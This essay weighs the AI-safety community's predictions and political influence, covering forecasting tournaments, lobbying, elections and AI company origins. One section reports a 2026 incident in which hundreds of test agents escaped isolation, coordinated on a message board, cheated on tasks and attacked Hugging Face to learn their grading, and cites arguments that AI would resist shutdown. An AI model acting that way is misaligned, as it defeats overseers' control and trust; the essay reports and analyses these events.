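The community's biggest success is its early claim that AI would become one of the most important issues in the world. Yudkowsky was working full-time on the dangers of superhuman AI by 2005, when most AI researchers ignored them. In 2019 Hanson still expected human-level AI to take at least a century. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had published a post in 2008 called *The Singularity Is Far*. Writing about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson admitted to "having failed to see as far ahead as they did" and told his readers to update their views too. His concession is better evidence than praise from a friend because he had publicly taken the opposite position.

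The idea was much older than the community. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, found that Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he saw the importance of the subject but got the date badly wrong.

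Others came closer on the date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, which sounded absurd to many people then but no longer does. He was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what would happen next. The rationalists stood out because they took the danger seriously enough to organise their working lives around it.

The claim that "AI will matter" can't be given a Brier score. It had no deadline, so anyone who kept repeating it would be right if AI ever became powerful. But it went against the opinion of most experts for at least a decade, and people had to give up other careers to act on it, so it deserves a good deal of credit, though only as one prediction.

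### What good forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held shortly before ChatGPT came out, gives a better comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for forecasts about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. From June to October 2022, they worked through four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

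According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts and the superforecasters did not come to agree, though the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion and money for good arguments hardly brought the two groups closer.

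By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four milestones that AI then reached. Three were scores on standard tests, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
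|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score on these four | 0.82 | 0.58 |

On the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835. Both groups would have done far better on all four by answering "50 per cent".

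Around the end of 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in public about how smoothly AI would improve, and tried to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's score is therefore 0.71 or better, compared with Christiano's 0.85. Yudkowsky also thought the gold was unlikely, but his forecast was closer than Christiano's or those of either group in the tournament. One question cannot show that he is generally better at forecasting AI.

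The superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting elections, wars and economies, but they underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists did. This suggests that general forecasting skill may not carry over to a technology that is changing quickly. It also suggests that in 2022 a forecaster's reputation for accuracy was a poor reason to dismiss people who expected fast progress.

The four milestones make the experts look better than they did across all the resolved questions, where the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public but failed to beat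 a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason not to rely on any single forecaster, including Yudkowsky.

The organisers also checked whether the most accurate participants were more or less worried about extinction, and found no meaningful correlation for any risk they examined. One can therefore cite the Olympiad as evidence that AI advanced faster than respectable opinion expected, but not as evidence that the pessimists are right about its consequences.

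The next batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

### How AI would fail

Predicting that AI will be powerful is easier than predicting how it will go wrong. Until recently, there was little evidence for checking predictions about how it would go wrong. Then, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

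OpenAI let a small team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate on site for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident* (2026). Cotra and two co-authors wrote the resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate on a shared message board and formed large teams to cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days, to try to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

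In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called the hack "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had considered possible. He thought that if someone had posted the story on LessWrong, readers would have complained that it was too neat and the humans too blind.

Several older predictions do fit. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that machines with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help them achieve it. Alexander's 2015 example of a machine that pursues its own reward instead of the task resembles agents hunting for the grading system. In a reply published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky complained that people building AGI took less care than engineers building an ordinary bridge. That complaint is hard to dismiss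 now that a company has lost track of hundreds of agents in its own tests.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) drew attention to the same pattern in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review published on 16 September, exactly a year after the book. In their account, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July some were hacking other companies, and an Anthropic model had manipulated people in a similar incident. Over the summer, groups of agents gathered resources, chose leaders, pressured each other and looked into their own mortality. Some sacrificed themselves for others, which a simple drive for self-preservation would not explain.

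Other details fit the old predictions badly. The agents came from one of the world's largest AI companies rather than a basement, and the company had trained them with enormous amounts of computing power after years of fairly steady progress. They misbehaved while people could still catch them and study what they had done, whereas Bostrom's treacherous machine cooperates until nobody can stop it. They were trying to do well on a test, and nobody died.

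Cotra's own reaction also complicates the claim that everyone in the field saw this coming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she listed five things she had been "very wrong about" when the investigation began. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers. Being wrong about the facts of one incident is different from believing that it could never happen, but Cotra had spent years on these risks and knew that a breach had occurred, and she still guessed its basic form wrong. The community predicted the general class of problems much better than it predicted this particular incident.

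Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms predicted that people would go on disputing what warning signs meant. Experts did disagree about the attack, much as he expected. Cotra called it a major warning shot that might be the last, and in an interview with Patel (2026), *Ajeya Cotra*, she discussed it as possibly the clearest one anybody will get. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) took a different view, seeking a middle ground between the AI safety community, which largely saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and the cybersecurity community. Yudkowsky was less right if he expected nobody to act, since the incidents brought warnings about extinction to a wider public and strengthened calls to slow down.

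### The predictions that remain

None of this tests the main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell a story the community worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story, foom warps the values the AI's makers tried to give it, and the AI ends up with no reason to keep people alive. Nobody has built an AI of that kind. The failures of 2026 make one step of the story more believable, since the agents pursued something their makers had not intended, but they don't show how fast an AI would improve or whether it would kill everyone. Kraus likewise thought the book's case depended on three unsettled questions.

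Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) went further and argued that the theory was unfalsifiable. They have a stake in the answer, since they run a company that aims to automate human work and introduced their essay by noting that critics accuse them of destroying the world. They still have a point, because if a model's misbehavior is evidence of danger and its good behavior may only be hiding its intentions, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

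Yudkowsky gave the right rule for such cases himself in 2007. If seeing something would make a person more confident, failing to see it has to make her less confident. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that alignment is very hard. She expects a serious incident by 2026 with a probability of 80 per cent if it is very hard and 40 per cent if it isn't. After an incident, her estimate should rise to

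(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

If the year had passed quietly, the estimate should have fallen to 0.25. The figures are invented, but anyone who now treats the Hugging Face attack as strong confirmation should be able to say how much a quiet summer would have reassured them, and their answer would be more convincing if they had given it in 2025.

Some members have made predictions with dates that allow them to be checked. Soares told Fortune in October 2026 that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares put the odds at better than even that humanity does not have ten years left. If people are still here in late 2036, his prediction will have been wrong, though that would not discredit him much if his odds were near even. If he is right, nobody will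 be left to confirm it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027, and that forecast will be much easier to check.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed a test for the whole community. Valentine suspected that its members would keep feeling that catastrophe was just around the corner, with the date always moving back a little, and proposed that they stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still felt basically as it had in June 2025. Valentine could not say precisely what "basically" meant and asked readers to help define it. Since then, hundreds of agents have attacked a company on their own initiative, so few people are likely to feel in 2028 that nothing has changed, though people may still disagree about whether the danger is any closer.

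## How much influence the early start bought

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year presidents and prime ministers wanted advice about AI. The early-credibility strategy was meant for such a moment. Rationalists and their allies got a large hearing for such a small movement. They have had less success changing the law, and governments later reversed or weakened several of their early gains there. AI companies have hired safety researchers and issued alarming warnings, but they have also kept building more capable models.

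### Jobs, signatures and a bestseller

Some of the preparation took place in Washington, where few LessWrong readers noticed it. Jason Matheny, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's strategic plan for AI in 2016, founded the think tank CSET in 2018 and later ran the RAND Corporation. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a LessWrong discussion from the summer of 2023, mentioned his career. Another participant, who had spent about a year and a half in Washington, knew 10 to 20 people well who worked on AI policy full-time or mainly because they wanted to improve it, and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks or in government.

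These people partly departed from Yudkowsky's message. By the same account, they tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent or more on LessWrong. They therefore cared more about policies that would be useful even if AI killed nobody. For example, they were interested in limiting China's supply of advanced chips, which would also make it easier for the United States to oversee AI development later.

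Philanthropists paid for some of these careers. A non-profit called Horizon trained fellows and covered their salaries while they worked in Congress or federal agencies, as a 1970 law allows. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article that relies on Politico's reporting, quotes Open Philanthropy as saying it was separate from Horizon. Horizon's founders had, however, started the fellowship as Open Philanthropy consultants. Money could get people into government jobs, but they still sounded odd there. Robin Hanson told the reporter of *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that effective altruists stood out for "talking about a whole different topic, in a whole different style".

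The most visible success came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Unlike the 2015 open letter, the statement was hard to sign without accepting that AI might cause human extinction.

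That autumn Britain set up an institute to test advanced AI models, and President Biden signed an executive order that made AI companies disclose more about their work. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* attributes both to the "inside game", or influence through experts, officials and company staff. It also credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, recruited skilled people from the leading AI companies, and other countries set up similar institutes.

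Yudkowsky and Soares reached a much wider audience in September 2025, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. Sales show that people were curious, but not how many readers agreed or would have worried anyway. Their dealings with one American senator are easier to trace.

### The senator from Vermont

Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's Berkeley offices in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On 25 March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. He told journalists that AI would affect jobs, democracy and privacy, and even "our very survival as human beings", Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports.

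In April, Sanders brought together American and Chinese researchers for a public discussion of existential risk (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). On 3 September, he proposed a ban on superintelligence (Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a new federal agency.

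Five years earlier, hardly anyone would have expected a senator to propose what MIRI wanted. But one meeting does not show that MIRI changed Sanders's mind, and he was listening to other people too. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), he chose Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra for the briefing on 16 September. Hinton's authority came from helping to invent the technology, while Cotra had come to the subject through effective altruism and had just investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

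### Laws and laboratories

The early gains in law proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. A year later he signed a milder Wiener bill that required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

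In Congress, industry lobbyists did well at first. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, after months of talks with IBM and its allies, said more of his colleagues were questioning whether advanced models were dangerous. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. Before legislating, he said, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

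Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by September 2026 Lieu was promoting a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system. Two years of argument may have helped persuade him, but he had asked for an example of concrete harm, and there were several that summer.

The kill-switch bill was one of at least half a dozen before Congress by November. ethanelasky (2026) listed them in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* and thought only the Sanders–Casar ban went much beyond modest measures. None of the main proposals had become law by early December. Sanders's earlier data-centre bill had never looked likely to pass, and one superforecaster gave it a "less than zero" chance.

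Influence on the companies is harder to measure. Safety researchers inside them have won substantial computing power for alignment work, according to Transformer, though critics fear that companies use this work for "safetywashing", to look responsible while racing ahead. The community's ideas did reach the people in charge. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, years before co-founding Anthropic, debated strategy with Yudkowsky. By October 2026, some companies were suggesting that the industry coordinate to slow down. Several community members had gained influence by founding or joining AI companies, though they did not want all of the effects this had.

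### What researchers and voters think

The best figures for experts come from a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues, which Alexander cites. They questioned researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Figures for the public come from NBC and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports the result of NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 congressional elections.

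| When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
| 2024 | The same researchers | 72% wanted more priority for safety research |
| 2025 | The public (Seismic) | Existential risk came last among worries about AI |
| Early 2026 | Americans (NBC) | 26% viewed AI positively, 46% negatively |
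| November 2026 | US voters (NBC exit poll) | 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote |

A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is alarming, but researchers who give that answer are far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Those who responded may also have been more worried than those who ignored the invitation.

The public's answers are harder to connect to the community. People can rank extinction last and still fear it, and Seismic polled people before the incidents of summer 2026. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer.

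### ChatGPT, Hinton or LessWrong?

ChatGPT is the natural explanation for why AI risk suddenly became a respectable concern in 2023. The rationalist community had been making its case since about 2005, and most politicians had ignored it. Because that advocacy had stayed much the same for 17 years, it cannot by itself explain the sudden change. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought it obvious that twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists had made the concern respectable, but better AI could have made people worry without that groundwork.

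The groundwork better explains what people became worried about. Governments were soon discussing extinction as well as cheating in schools and lost jobs, and people who had spent years on the subject were available to brief them. Without that groundwork, a talking computer program might have led to a debate only about schools and jobs. But the debate about extinction might have happened without the rationalists too, since the idea was older than their movement and Hollywood films had made it familiar.

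The cases of Hinton and Bengio make the influence of the early start harder to judge. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Bengio turned to activism the same year. Hinton said at the time that he had expected machines cleverer than people to be 30 to 50 years away until recent systems changed his mind, which suggests that visible progress persuaded him. Their endorsements also influenced officials who had never heard of LessWrong, as Stuart Russell's had influenced AI researchers in 2014. But by 2023 the arguments had been circulating in their field for almost a decade, and may have shaped their views too.

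The events of 2026 come closer to testing how much influence the early start gave. On 12 August, Salon published *Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate* (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, and Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) attributed the growing demand for rules to the warnings from Anthropic.

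The argument had not changed in those four weeks, but Congress responded when insiders made it soon after AI agents had attacked a real company. This suggests that visible danger and well-placed messengers mattered more than MIRI's reputation. Yet one of the employees who backed Coxon, Evan Hubinger, had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. The early start had helped produce people Congress would listen to, even if it would not have listened to them while they were at MIRI.

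Researchers' answers from before and after ChatGPT could help separate these causes. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for instance through human extinction. The wording differed from the 2024 survey's, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but concern among researchers was clearly widespread before ChatGPT or Hinton's resignation. A survey that asked researchers where they first met the argument would show how much of that concern came from the community.

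An organisation that briefs legislators could choose at random whom to brief first, then compare the two groups' statements and votes. Historians could compare the text of new laws with drafts that MIRI and others had circulated beforehand. Close matches would show that preparation mattered, even if the laws passed because of a crisis. Researchers could also look at countries where the rationalist community has hardly any members but the same chatbots arrived at about the same time. If officials there became worried about extinction just as quickly, the rationalists deserve less credit.

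Until someone does this work, the most likely answer is that visible progress in AI created most of the demand for advice, and the community shaped part of what people heard. The community probably had the most influence on researchers and officials, and the least on voters.

### "Why was it not obvious back then?"

A first-time poster who had read LessWrong for at least ten years started the 2023 discussion. He quoted Scott Alexander's remark that the community's epistemic rationality had probably got far ahead of its instrumental rationality. Since members had long expected a few large companies or laboratories to build dangerous AI, he argued, they should have prepared for a political fight. He imagined media training, slogans, lobbyists and answers to common objections, ready before the spring of 2023. He thought that in twenty years they could have trained a generation for key government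 jobs, and that this would have been easier than training alignment researchers.

Several people replied that he was judging with hindsight, which he readily admitted. Others said the community had been far too small. A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute recalled noticing in about 2019 that researchers on AI safety and researchers on AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination, were becoming hostile to each other. He had specific ideas for making peace before the quarrel became public, but when he asked who had time to work on it, the answer was "no one". A project on communicating clearly about existential risk failed for the same reason. Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. The former member thought this was a better use of Ord's time, since people at the United Nations had read it and begun to take AI seriously.

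Staff were scarce, but according to another reply, people at MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong had also actively resisted the idea of persuading the masses, partly because they feared it would damage their own thinking. In mid-2022 a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk caused a row on the forum because it seemed too political. An organiser insisted that it wasn't meant for political outreach, but thought the site's norms had discouraged work that many members later considered necessary.

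Yudkowsky's mistaken forecast of how AI would be built also affected what the community prepared for. One participant explained that the usual scenario in the early 2000s was "some bright guy building AI in his basement". If superintelligence arrived that way, lobbying Congress would be pointless, because the decisive events would be over before any legislator knew about them. The poster accepted this explanation at once.

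Some people had seen the change coming. A member of the Center for AI Safety said that well-connected guests at a party in 2022 were growing anxious about AI, and that he then gave up much of his technical work to write for wider audiences. He finished one paper and held it back until GPT-4 was released, when more people would be paying attention. A researcher at an AI company had also expected the subject to become mainstream, but he thought this would happen gradually and the community would demand more as more people came to agree. If he had known how sudden the change would be, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready in advance.

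The person who credited twenty years of groundwork disagreed that the effort had failed. He pointed out that newspapers were sympathetic, polls were encouraging and Britain was spending millions, all soon after the collapse of FTX had embarrassed effective altruism. He thought only someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that anything short of strict international treaties meant doom could call this a failure.

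Both sides are partly right. The community had experts and arguments ready in 2023 and used them well. But it had not prepared demands that many people could support, or an organisation to press for them. Without these, it quickly lost its early gains.

### Crying wolf

People who had kept their credibility in reserve for a crisis also had to decide when to use it. In 2023 some effective altruists came to share Hanson's fear that early warnings would discredit later ones. If the alarm looked silly by 2028, they worried, politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be unwilling to do so again. Others replied that AI would by then be so impressive that nobody would laugh, and that a campaign takes months to prepare, so waiting for the perfect moment would mean missing it.

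So far the replies have held up better. Lawmakers were more worried in September 2026 than in 2023, and the incidents that summer had made the warnings easier to believe. But the concern had some basis. A senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who brought the lawmaker such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Coxon mentioned the end of the decade, so many people will judge him when 2030 arrives, whatever caveats he attached.

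Gabriel Alfour, whose group ControlAI briefs politicians about extinction risk, thinks the worry about credibility is misplaced. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most politicians and members of the public had never heard of superintelligence or its risks. Safety organisations, in Alfour's view, acted as though people had heard the case and rejected it, so they worried about respectability when they should have been telling people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* similarly argues that good safety practices exist but nobody enforces them, because the people who run AI policy mostly don't believe there is a problem. If these arguments are right, the community spent years building credibility for conversations it could have had much earlier.

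### MIRI goes public

MIRI has changed sides in this argument more completely than any other organisation. According to Transformer, MIRI's leaders treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades. They wrote mostly for people willing to read very long essays. In 2024 MIRI announced a turn to policy and public communication, and it later drafted an international treaty. Soares toured to promote the book, and on 21 March 2026 he spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's headquarters.

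Understanding AI described a protest of about 200 people as the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. Six months before the larger protest, hundreds of people opposed to a data centre came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred spoke, the meeting went on past two in the morning, and the developer later withdrew.

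The San Francisco protest was small partly by design. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, was still seeking influence through people inside the companies. He wanted to win over Anthropic's employees, so he asked only that companies agree to pause if all the others did. The previous September he had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind with the same demand. Four months later a journalist asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support such a pause, and he answered "I think so." His answer did not commit him to anything until his rivals agreed.

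Supporters of a broader campaign want the safety movement to join forces with people who are angry about jobs, chatbots that harm children, and data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a populist group, told Transformer that safety advocates could never match the industry's money unless they allied with larger constituencies. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing". Yet the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the origins of Humans First to effective altruists.

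The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement. He thinks the safety community's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague support of most voters, and that a clumsy campaign could lose both. A coalition that took up every complaint about AI might also drop extinction, the complaint fewest people share, from its demands. Some campaigns against data centres rest on exaggerated claims about water, which is awkward for a community that prides itself on accuracy. But he also calls the methods of 2023 obsolete in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, because the politics have changed.

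Violence is also a danger. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence, and that decades of warnings about climate change had not led to comparable attacks on oil executives.

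Donors have generally preferred to fund people working for influence from inside institutions. The Center for AI Policy instead tried to persuade Congress directly to pass strong safety laws. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote that it could not get money from traditional funders and would close within 30 days without funding. This supports Alfour's complaint about respectability, although funders might have had doubts about the organisation itself.

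### Money and the 2026 elections

The strongest organised opposition came from Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Its backers argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and they want one federal law to replace state laws.

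Leading the Future's most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The super PAC and its main rival, the pro-regulation Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June, but he said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

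After that, the industry's money bought less. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI committees were changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculated that most of the money cryptocurrency and AI committees spent in competitive races had backed losers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom AI committees supported lost.

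The industry did not always outspend its opponents. By Gage's count, safety and populist committees had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, while the industry's committees had spent $27.9 million. All 11 candidates opposed by two populist committees lost, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. As White notes about the industry's own boasts, a committee can choose races that already favor its side. 2026 was also a bad year for Republicans.

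Voters seem to have cared most about what was being built near them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed the AI backlash in key races largely to anger about data centres, and the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them. The backlash has given Congress a reason to act on AI, which two decades of rationalist essays had not done. But the rationalists did not start it, and many of its supporters have probably never heard of them.

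The older kind of influence may matter more when laws are being drafted. In November ethanelasky thought Congress might pass a bipartisan safety bill in its next session, and that the text of any such bill was still open because few voters were following the details. Some drafts would have the government license independent organisations to inspect AI companies. People involved in the drafting said the conditions might include a requirement that inspectors be for-profit businesses, which could exclude METR.

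## Whether the warnings sped up the technology

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." In the tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find money when the subject was far from respectable. Altman also called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, the early-credibility strategy backfired at its last step, and years of warnings brought the danger closer.

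*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) made the same charge at length. To convince an ambitious person that superhuman AI might end the world, one must first convince him that it is possible and would be enormously powerful, and he may then decide to build it. The records are fairly good evidence of whether members of the community helped to start the AI companies, but much weaker evidence of their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

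### From the Singularity Summit to Anthropic

DeepMind is the best-documented case. Peter Thiel funded the Singularity Institute and, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, founded the Singularity Summits with the institute and Ray Kurzweil. The New Atlantis reported that on a 2009 panel with Yudkowsky, Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, among that year's speakers. According to a Substack *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

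Hassabis had been preparing for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he opened with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and pitched the company the next day. Business Insider reported that Thiel invested about $2.25 million. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Thiel got half the company for roughly that sum. He said Hassabis had "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

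This is strong evidence that the community's events and contacts helped DeepMind start when it did, but weaker evidence that the warnings did. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and Legg had written his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis spent a year rehearsing his opening line to Thiel, so he would probably have reached him without Yudkowsky's introduction. Thiel seems to have been persuaded of AI's promise but not its danger. In a September 2025 lecture, he said that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

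Some accounts exaggerate the community's role. Landau-Taylor calls Jaan Tallinn a "critical early investor" in DeepMind. *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* makes a similar claim. Tallinn corrected it, writing that he had not taken part in the first funding round and that his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

OpenAI's origins are more complicated. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog the following February. Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, and within a year both had co-founded OpenAI. But Musk also had a grudge. In Mallaby's account, he once told Hassabis that people could flee to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind and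 lost it to Google. He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In 2015 Altman suggested that he and Musk start a rival.

A LessWrong *Book review* of the biography quotes Mallaby's judgement that if Musk could not build AI himself, he wanted nobody to build it. Rivalry might therefore have been enough to motivate him without Bostrom's book. Still, people are much more likely to fight over a technology if they think it will decide the future, and the community had been spreading the idea that AI would.

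Musk and Altman responded to the idea by doing the opposite of what many of its advocates wanted. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Alexander recalled that in the early 2010s people working on alignment were trying above all to avoid a race. They hoped DeepMind would keep its lead, go slowly and get everything right. Hassabis likewise wanted the best researchers on one team, rather like the Manhattan Project. He had invited Musk to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and felt betrayed when Musk helped launch a competitor.

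Altman's tweet is first-hand testimony about OpenAI but hearsay about DeepMind. He also had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who had been criticising him in public, and few replies could have stung more. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats Altman's statement that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, but this is not independent evidence. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI is hard to believe, given how many people invented the methods and paid for the computers.

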